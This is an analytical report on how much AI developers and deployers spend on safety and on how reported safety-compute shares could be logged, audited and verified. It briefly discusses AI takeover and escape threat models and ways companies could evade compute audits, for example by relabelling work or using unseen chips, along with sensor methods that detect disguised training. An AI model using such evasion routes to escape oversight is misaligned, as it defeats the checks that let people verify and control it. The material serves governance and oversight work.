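Most organisations that use AI have never trained a model, so they have no research compute to divide between safety and capability. They spend their safety money on access rules, filters they buy or borrow, tests of a single product, legal review, and staff who check the results. The money for this kind of checking goes to salaries rather than chips. *The AI ethics trust engine*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, describes a financial firm that checked all 165 inputs of a credit-scoring model for fairness and removed three that had no causal link to a borrower's ability to repay.

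Surveys provide most of the evidence about what deployers spend, and several of the best-known ones come from companies that sell help with AI governance.

### IBM's figures for AI ethics

IBM surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries and published the results in October 2025. Their companies spent 7.0% of their AI budgets on AI ethics in 2024, and the executives expected that share to rise to 8.6% in 2025. IBM counted training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research as ethics spending. It estimated that AI makes up 10 to 12% of IT spending, so the 7.0% comes to less than 1% of a typical IT budget.

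IBM's earlier figures make the trend unclear. *The CEO's guide to generative AI*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2023, put the 2018 share at 3%.

| When IBM published or collected the figure | Share in 2018 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3% | Not given | Nearly 9% (forecast) |
| Early 2024 | Not given | 4.3% (forecast) | 5.2% (forecast) |
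| October 2025 | Not given | 7.0% (reported) | 8.6% (forecast) |

Over two years, the forecast for 2025 fell from nearly 9% to 5.2% and then rose to 8.6%. IBM thinks the jump from 4.3% to 7.0% means companies spent more than they had planned. But the 4.3% apparently comes from an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 5,000 executives about generative AI in general, while the 7.0% comes from a smaller group who answered questions about AI ethics. The change of sample could explain much of the jump.

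The 7.0% is also hard to reconcile with other answers in the same survey. IBM divided the companies into quarters by their ethics share, and all but the lowest quarter reported spending at least 6% of their AI budget on ethics. But only 43% of companies had at least partly adopted a set of AI ethics principles, 35% had a team to organise the work, and 34% trained employees in it. Even if every company with principles was in the top three quarters, about a third of all the companies claimed to spend 6% or more without having adopted any principles, which cost almost nothing to write. Some of them may have spent the money on privacy or security tools instead, but many executives probably guessed too high.

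IBM found that companies in the top quarter for ethics spending reported about 30% more operating profit from AI than those in the bottom quarter. This is weak evidence that ethics spending pays for itself, because profitable companies can more easily afford it. IBM, which sells governance software and consulting, acknowledges that ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit.

### Budgets by company size

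Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives dollar figures for how much companies expected to invest in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. The figures come from a survey with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the survey covered about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. None of the responses came from China.

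| Company revenue | Under $1 million | $1–5 million | $5–25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 40% | 40% | 18% | 2% |
| $1–10 billion | 22% | 37% | 32% | 9% |
| $10–30 billion | 12% | 32% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 3% | 15% | 41% | 41% |

Larger companies expected to spend more, but not necessarily a larger share of their revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue and a $1 million budget spends 0.2% of its revenue, while one with $50 billion and a $50 million budget spends 0.1%. The table is of little use for studying small firms, because its first row groups a five-person start-up with companies that employ thousands.

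McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million have more mature safety practices and are far more likely to profit substantially from AI. Very large companies are overrepresented in that group, so size may explain part of the difference.

In the same survey, more respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%) than a lack of resources or budget (48%). The survey also found that 44% of respondents were worried about AI systems taking unintended actions, but only 29% were working to prevent this.

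### An official survey from Britain

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers businesses of all sizes. The research company Ipsos collected the answers between August and December 2025. The survey found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had cybersecurity practices to manage AI's risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

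DSIT asked only about cybersecurity practices, and not about spending. A business that carefully checks a chatbot's answers for mistakes could truthfully say it had no such practices. Still, the survey is better evidence about ordinary businesses than IBM's or McKinsey's, because DSIT designed the sample to represent them and doesn't sell governance services.

Survey results depend heavily on who is sampled. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 89% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI. DSIT's figure was only 31%, even though it included businesses that were just considering AI. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. In the technical report for an earlier edition of its survey, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), DSIT warns that surveys without very small organisations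 miss the overwhelming majority of businesses.

### Why the answers run high or low

Few companies have a line for AI ethics in their accounts, so an executive asked for a percentage usually has to estimate it. In IBM's survey, the middle half of companies gave figures between 6% and 9%. That range is probably narrower than the range of actual budgets across 18 industries, because people who are guessing tend to choose moderate numbers.

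Executives may also count different things as AI ethics spending. IBM's definition of AI ethics includes privacy, fairness, misuse, inclusion and environmental sustainability, so a company could count a project to save electricity. Other companies leave out work that belongs in the total. Information security has the main responsibility for AI governance at 21% of the organisations in Stanford HAI's report, risk and compliance at 19%, and a dedicated AI governance role at 17%. A head of compliance answering a survey may not know what the security team spends.

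Total AI spending is just as uncertain. People Matters reports that a later IBM study found AI made up just under 15% of IT budgets in 2025, compared with 10 to 12% in the ethics survey. Respondents to the later study expected AI's share to grow by 71% by 2027. If IT and ethics budgets stayed constant, that growth would reduce ethics spending from 8.6% of AI spending to 5.0%.

Finally, people whose company has an ethics programme are more likely to answer questions about one. McKinsey chose respondents who were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, so its sample would rarely include a company with nobody in such a role. This probably pushes the reported budgets up. Forgetting to count security and support staff pushes them down, but the mismatch between budgets and practices in IBM's survey suggests that the upward bias is stronger.

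### Software sales as a rough check

Sales forecasts don't depend on executives' memories of their budgets, though they are estimates too. In August, Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice about technology, forecast that customers would spend $2.8 billion on products for securing AI in 2026. The named categories were:

| Product | What it does | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protects a company's own AI product from attack | $508 million |
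| AI usage control | Limits which AI tools employees can use, and how | $433 million |
| AI governance platforms | Keep records of AI systems, risks and compliance | $275 million |
| AI gateways | Check and route traffic between a company's software and the models | $251 million |

Six months earlier, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had forecast $492 million in spending on AI governance in 2026. The gap shows how loosely the industry uses the word "governance", though the two forecasts may cover different products.

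The $2.8 billion is 4.4% of the $64 billion that Gartner (2026) expected customers to spend on AI models and platforms. It is 0.1% of all AI spending, which Gartner (2026) put at $2.5 trillion, with more than half going to infrastructure such as servers.

Without infrastructure and cybersecurity, Gartner's total is about $1.1 trillion. IBM's 7% of that for AI ethics would be about $78 billion, nearly 28 times the forecast for security and governance products. Staff and consultants could account for part of the difference, and companies may not count all the software in Gartner's total as AI. But the gap is another reason to suspect that 7% is too high for the average deployer.

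### A small firm with 10,000 messages a day

Pellwick is a hypothetical firm whose chatbot advises tenants about their rights. It receives 10,000 messages a day, or 3.65 million a year. Pellwick can use a free moderation service or pay for a filter that applies a written policy. The paid filter costs $0.00045 per message, the price calculated earlier for the smaller of OpenAI's open filter models. It flags 0.2% of messages, or 20 a day, and a part-time reviewer spends five minutes on each. The wages, fees and flag rates are invented.

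| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Free moderation service | 3.65 million messages × $0 | $0 |
| Paid filter | 3.65 million messages × $0.00045 | $1,640 |
| Part-time reviewer | 20 messages × 5 minutes × 365 days × $30 an hour | $18,250 |
| Testing the product | 40 hours × $100 | $4,000 |
| Legal review | 10 hours × $400 | $4,000 |
| Total with the paid filter | | $27,890 |

The reviewer costs 11 times as much as the paid filter and makes up about two thirds of the total. Reviewing one flagged message costs $2.50, as much as filtering more than 5,500 messages. If the free service were less accurate and flagged 0.4% of messages, the reviewer's pay would double to $36,500, and choosing that service would cost Pellwick about $16,600 a year more than using the paid filter. A small firm should therefore compare filters' false alarms before their prices.

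Below about 4,400 messages a day, testing and legal review would cost more than human review. At a million messages a day, human review would cost $1.8 million and the filter $164,000. The $8,000 for testing and legal review would be less than 1% of the total, although a firm of that size would need to spend more on both.

Pellwick could give very different answers to IBM's survey. Suppose it pays $38,000 a year for the main model and $120,000 for an engineer. Adding the safety costs brings its AI spending to about $186,000, of which safety is 15%. If the owner thinks of the reviewer as customer support and leaves that salary out of both safety spending and total AI spending, the share is 6%. If Pellwick uses the free filter and skips the review, testing and legal advice, as a very small firm easily might, the share is zero.

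### What the firm inherits from the developer

When Pellwick buys access to a model, it also benefits from safety work the developer has already paid for. A developer can spread the cost of a $750,000 evaluation over a million customers, at 75 cents each. Pellwick has to pay the full $4,000 to test its own product, because nobody else uses it.

| Protection | Model on the developer's service | Model the firm downloads and runs |
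|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Inherited | Inherited, but further training can weaken it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inherited | Inherited for the original version only |
| Filters against serious misuse, such as weapons | Inherited if the developer runs them on that service | The firm's job |
| Watching for abusive users | Shared, since the developer may see only the firm's account | The firm's job |
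| Correct advice on the product's subject | The firm's job | The firm's job |
| Control over customers' data | Shared | The firm's job |

The inherited filters would not stop Pellwick's most likely failure, a confident but wrong answer about an eviction deadline, because Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with weapons. Only someone who knows housing law would notice the mistake, so Pellwick needs its own tests and a reviewer with that knowledge. It also has to repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model, since the new one may make different mistakes.

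Many small firms probably don't know exactly which safety measures they have inherited from a model's developer. DSIT found that only 12% of businesses with fewer than ten employees and 22% of those with 10 to 49 formally reviewed the cybersecurity risks of their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses. Reading a developer's terms and safety documents might take Pellwick a day, which is much less trouble than discovering later that a filter didn't cover its product.

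Stanford HAI notes that it remains unclear whether the companies that develop AI systems or those that buy them should be accountable for harm. But a deployer can't count on passing the blame to its supplier. IBM cites a Berlin bank that was fined €300,000 after software rejected a credit application without the explanation that European privacy law requires. That fine would pay for more than ten years of Pellwick's safety programme.

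## How much should be spent, and how a reported share could be checked

A fine like the Berlin bank's makes a company pay for harm to its own customer. Much of the harm a powerful model could do would fall on other people, such as the owners of computers that an escaped agent breaks into. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on safety than society would want.

### Why a company may spend too little

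Suppose Tarnmoor, the hypothetical developer, runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, which averages $500 million of damage a year. A safety project that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year, so society would gain from it. But if lawsuits and lost sales made Tarnmoor bear only a fifth of the damage, the project would save the company just $50 million a year, and Tarnmoor would lose money by paying for it.

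Competition makes the shortfall worse. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a developer that holds a model back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If every developer had such a rule, the least careful one could lead all the others to spend less on safety.

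If American AI companies slowed down, they would lose less of their lead over Chinese developers than many people assume, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. Chinese developers now learn from American models' answers and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely.

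But a developer also has selfish reasons to spend on safety. Customers will leave an assistant that deletes their files. A good reputation also helps with hiring, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But thezvi suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters.

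Product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, could make a developer pay for harm to outsiders too. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether it does. It probably works best for harm that is common enough to insure against and easy to trace to one product. It works badly for disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. At an assumed $10 million per life, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage, more than seven times the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. Once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it stands to lose no more from a disaster ten times worse.

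Customers and courts therefore give developers good reasons to prevent everyday failures, but much weaker reasons to prevent rare catastrophes.

### What extra safety compute buys in Gan's model

Gan built an economic model of how a developer should divide its compute when a catastrophe is possible. It covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

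The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up every month that a capable model is in use, and part comes with each step up in capability, however slowly the developer takes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both parts. The risk in any month is:

monthly risk = (risk from use + risk from new capability) × e^(−*S*)

Adding up the monthly risks over the whole period gives the total hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

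*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

At full speed *P* is 75%, which corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Gan then imagines a regulator that can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the regulator moved the same share throughout, safety research would get 14.8% of the compute and customers 35.2%. Customers would lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of its value, because Gan assumes they give up the least valuable uses first.

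The regulator does better by giving safety research more of its extra compute early. Knowledge gained in the first months reduces the risk in all the later ones, and early compute is less valuable to customers because the models are still weaker. With this timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. The extra safety research cuts *H* by roughly half in both cases, although the probability drops by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second.

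These benefits come despite steeply diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of what the developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster. Nearly tripling it to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster.

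These probabilities are based on forecasters' guesses, not on findings about the real world. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where the forecasters offered it only as an example and said they were highly uncertain. They also guessed that strict, independently assessed limits on risk could reduce the 75% to around 40%. Gan treated 40% as the result of a 12-month pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to help that much. Those guesses therefore determine both how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works in the model. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little could put that assumption into the same equations and find that the extra compute was mostly wasted.

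Gan also chose the limit on the sacrifice, 11.5%, and calculated the best way to use it, so the resulting safety share of 14.8% isn't an estimate of the ideal share. The model assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. It includes only one developer, and Gan caps the delay to any milestone at 12 months instead of modelling rivals.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The regulator could also take the extra compute from capability research rather than from customers. Customers would then avoid a period of slower or scarcer service, but new capabilities would arrive later. Halving the share for capability research would extend the 18 months to about 22.

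A delay gives researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's calculations, the first effect is larger, and a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. Whether this is worth the delay depends on what happens to the chips when capability research is finished.

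| Once capability research ends | Customers' share of compute rises to | Hazard cut per unit of lost service if customers pay | Hazard cut if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its chips can serve customers | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None of its chips can serve customers | 45% (no rise) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first row, customers gain a lot from an early finish and would lose much of that gain in a delay, so the compute should come from their share rather than from capability research. In the second row, they gain little from an early finish, so capability research is the better source. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute.

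The better source of compute for safety also depends on how a developer already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than about 64%, it's the better source even when customers could use all of its chips afterwards. Gan compares this threshold with the 73% or more of Anthropic's compute spending that didn't go to paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. But if research was only 66% of the spending, as Tom's Hardware estimates, and 6% of that was safety work, capability research took 62%, just under the threshold. Current evidence doesn't settle which source is better for Anthropic.

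The case for taking compute from capability research rather than from customers is clearer if the sacrifice is larger, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left. When Gan triples the limit from 11.5% to 34.5%, capability research is the better source no matter how many chips customers could use later.

### What people would pay to avoid the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts instead from the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people pay, or accept in higher wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. In the United States it is around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual economic output (GDP) per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years,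 people should be willing to pay about $5,000 a year each to avoid it, or roughly 5% of GDP.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if people placed no value on future generations. For the United States, 1% would be about $300 billion a year, nearly 400 times what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year at its estimated rate for the first half of 2026.

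The result depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. The $5,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of it, people should pay at most $500 a year, and if nobody knew how to reduce the risk, they should pay nothing. Jones's estimate also covers all of society, including governments, so it doesn't show what share of its budget any company should spend. Gan notes that Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI, should pay for safety research.

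### Proposed minimums

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two dozen colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The share applies to each year's budget, so the sum would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its 2023 compute. To meet the proposal with compute alone in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have had to devote about $2.2 billion of its estimated $6.5 billion in research compute to this work. That is more than five times the estimated $390 million represented by its 6% share. But "ethical use" is broad and could include work that Anthropic left out of its 6%.

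A third is a round number that makes safety a similar priority to capability research. It doesn't come from a calculation like Gan's or Jones's.

The AI Futures Project proposed much higher minimums in *How to pace the US frontier*. Once AI can fully automate programming, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. A trial would come first, with only 5 to 20% going to safety. At 5%, regulators could accept the result even if companies secretly used all the safety compute to make models more capable.

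In November 2026, Dean and Larsen, who work at the same organisation, published a more detailed plan that starts with disclosure. They illustrate it with two budgets for a typical large developer, one at full speed and one after a deliberate slowdown. The budgets below count customer traffic as capability research when the company uses it to train models.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
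|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers gain the most compute. Research that doesn't advance capabilities, mainly safety research but also some product work, rises from 4% to 11% of all compute. Its share of research compute rises from about 6% to more than a third, mostly because capability research shrinks.

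The classifiers' share rises from 4% to 11% mainly because there is more customer traffic to filter. In both budgets, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as customers do. That proportion is high compared with the 1% overhead that Anthropic reports for its current filter. At 1%, a developer that gave customers half of its compute would need only about 0.5% of the total for filtering. A company that had to spend 11% of its compute on classifiers might have trouble using it all, unless it counted the monitoring of its own agents.

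Dean and Larsen estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to prepare stricter rules. They published the plan quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any of its details.

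The proposals are easier to compare when they use the same totals:

| Proposal or scenario | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's regulator, at a constant rate | 14.8% | 23% |
| Bengio and colleagues | Depends on the research budget | 33%, if applied to compute |
| Dean and Larsen, full speed | 4% | 6% |
| Dean and Larsen, slowed down | 11% | 37% |
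| AI Futures Project's earlier minimums | 25% | 83% |

The last row shows that a modest-sounding minimum can be extreme when combined with a cap on capability research. A company that moved from Dean and Larsen's full-speed budget to these minimums would give safety research about six times as much compute. But safety's share of research compute would rise from 6% to 83%, because capability research would shrink from 66% of all compute to 5%.

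### Objections to a minimum

Safety budgets may grow faster than the supply of good research ideas. At Anthropic's current rate of compute spending, 11% would be about $4.4 billion a year. That is $37 million of compute for each of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there, five times the average for all employees. AI agents can use some of that compute without new hires, but someone has to choose the questions and judge the answers. A company that had to meet a minimum by December might simply repeat its existing experiments on bigger models.

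A minimum also rewards companies for relabeling existing work as safety. If Tarnmoor counted its $500 million of instruction training as safety, its share of research compute would rise from 6% to 18.5% without any new work. It could reach a third by adding some work on reliability, which customers want anyway.

Even genuine safety research can speed up capability research. For example, a method for finding out why a model makes mistakes may help its developer build a better one. The AI Futures Project projects that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Since the plan allows only 5% for it, this side effect would double the effective amount of capability research.

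To address the last two objections, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of the required safety research and nearly all of the code. A company that did capability research under a safety label would then pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors could check whether the company had published the work much more easily than they could decide what the work was for. However, companies would avoid using their best models and methods in research they had to publish, so the research might be less relevant to the systems that matter most. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

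A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, points out that a very large part of the recent acceleration in progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a developer held to 20% will be able to do as much with it after a year as it could have done with 40% before. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, captures some of these gains, but thezvi notes that it also varies with how a model splits text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare.

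Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They would set thresholds for when AI that does AI research becomes dangerous, and wait until a company crossed one before encouraging it to move resources away from its riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to avoid rules that put careful companies at a disadvantage. A voluntary minimum would do that if only careful companies adopted it.

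A government could also limit the risk and let companies decide how much to spend on reducing it, which the AI Futures Project would eventually prefer. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1% a month. Even that limit is loose, since three companies at 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. Companies would get credit for whatever made their models safer, including cheap measures that don't show up in a budget. But the risk would be harder to assess than chip-hours are to count, because assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, under pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake.

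### Deciding what counts as capability research

Anyone counting chip-hours first needs a rule for sorting them. Westover and Sheffield wrote theirs for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit capability research. Their definition is meant to ensure that a company that cuts back on the covered activities makes slower progress, even if it tries to get around the rule by renaming or rearranging its projects. They also want the definition to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

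Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be an easy definition that meets all of these conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they see benefits in letting customers use the models, and because it would give companies no reason to move compute to safety. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop either exemption if it proved too hard to enforce.

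When in doubt, they count an activity as capability research, because they would rather include some work that doesn't speed up progress than miss some that does. They also don't worry much about how to classify activities that need very little compute. Both choices are sensible for limiting capability research but make the definition less suitable for measuring safety effort. It would leave out mixed projects and barely count a valuable study that used ten researchers and hardly any chips.

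Dean and Larsen are about as strict. Their definition covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, creating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of the company's own models to help with these. They admit that many cases are unclear, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't advance capabilities much with compute that falls outside the definition.

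Suppose a quarter of the compute Tarnmoor uses for safety research also made its models more capable. A strict definition that excluded this compute would lower its safety share of research compute from 6% to 4.5%, while a rival doing the same work under a looser definition would still report 6%. A minimum share therefore needs a definition that applies to every company.

### Log, classify, publish, audit

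The plan by Dean and Larsen has four steps. First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. For research, the log records who owned the job, which chips it used and for how long, and which code and data it used. It also links each job to any jobs or agents it started, so an auditor can trace a large experiment back to the person or agent who launched it. For work done by a model, the log includes the model's name, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used for training. It also includes the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer prevents the company from keeping it.

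Second, the company adds up the chip-hours and classifies them, with AI sorting some jobs and people sorting others. It first has to convert different chips to a common unit. If a safety team has 1,000 old chips and a capability team has 1,000 new ones that are four times as powerful, the safety team has half of the chip-hours but only a fifth of the computing power. The company also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle, so that it doesn't hide work as idle time or understate its research budget.

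Third, the company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Frequent reports would fix one of the problems with Anthropic's sample week, because a company couldn't pick a flattering period. Each report would explain the method, give the conversion rates between chips, and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen.

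A sample of this size would catch large errors but could miss small ones. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, there would be only a 4% chance that the sample of 30 projects would miss it. If the true figure was 2%, the chance would be 55%. The sample also relies on honest descriptions, so somebody has to compare them with the code.

Fourth, an independent auditor checks the report. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see did what the company reported, and that the company has no other chips elsewhere, since a perfect record of one data centre is of little use if the company does its capability research in another. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI down needs both checks, including rules that don't mention compute. For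 example, a company banned from using its newest model for research could obey the ban on the computers the auditor knows about and ignore it on the rest.

Counting chips is the easier of the two jobs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon, partly because only a few companies have enough compute to matter. Auditors could compare a company's log with its electricity use, chip purchases and cloud bills.

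Physical measurements can help check what the chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip and used recordings of permitted work to train a program to flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was training a model without permission, including when Kimpson tried to disguise the training. It usually detected the training within seconds.

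It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own sensor, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on genuine recordings of permitted work. It only separates training from other uses, and the current does not show whether a model is being trained for a safety experiment or a capability experiment.

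To find out what a project is really for, auditors need access to people and documents. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with the same access as employees should be enough within one country, and that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might even be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh. An employee who knows that a "safety" project is really for the next product can tell auditors so, which no sensor could detect.

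### How large the error might be

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their procedure could withstand a company trying hard to evade it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. The size of that error depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it's 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports using 20% of its compute for capability research might really be using about 21%. If it's six percentage points of all compute, the company might be using 26%, and the error would be larger than the entire 4% that the full-speed budget gives to research outside capabilities.

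The second kind of error would be tolerable for a rule that cut capability research from 66% to 20%, because the reduction would still be large. But it would be too large an error for comparing companies whose safety shares differ only slightly. An auditor whose estimates could be off by six percentage points couldn't tell a company that spent 4% of its compute on safety research from one that spent 9%.

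Some errors can occur without anyone lying. A manager who wants to meet a target may sincerely believe that a borderline project is mostly about safety, and a hundred such decisions can change the total substantially. Dean and Larsen also mention that executives could deceive the public, or employees could deceive the executives. They expect that if the report had legal consequences, the chief executive and the board would check the numbers themselves, because they would be responsible for any mistakes.

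Audits would cost little compared with the spending they cover. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of tokens (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute every four minutes in 2026. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the tokens, which were the investigators' main tool. Stan reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent organisations that verify AI by 2028. Certification could make an auditor's qualifications easier to trust, but it wouldn't by itself settle who should pay.

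### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these duties requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety or what share of its compute goes to safety research.

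Some laws rely on counts of compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in California, New York and Michigan that also use training compute or cost. Companies therefore already need to track how much compute goes into a model. These thresholds determine which models or companies the rules cover, and a developer can tell whether it meets them without separating safety research from its other work.

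Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put their compute reports into the frameworks that SB 53 already requires. A company that misrepresented its compliance with its own framework would be breaking the law, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic now spends on compute in 13 minutes. Dean and Larsen would therefore move the reports to financial disclosures as soon as possible, or have a law require them directly. Anthropic now has public shareholders and could include its safety share in its financial reports without waiting for a new law. Investors could sue if that figure were false.
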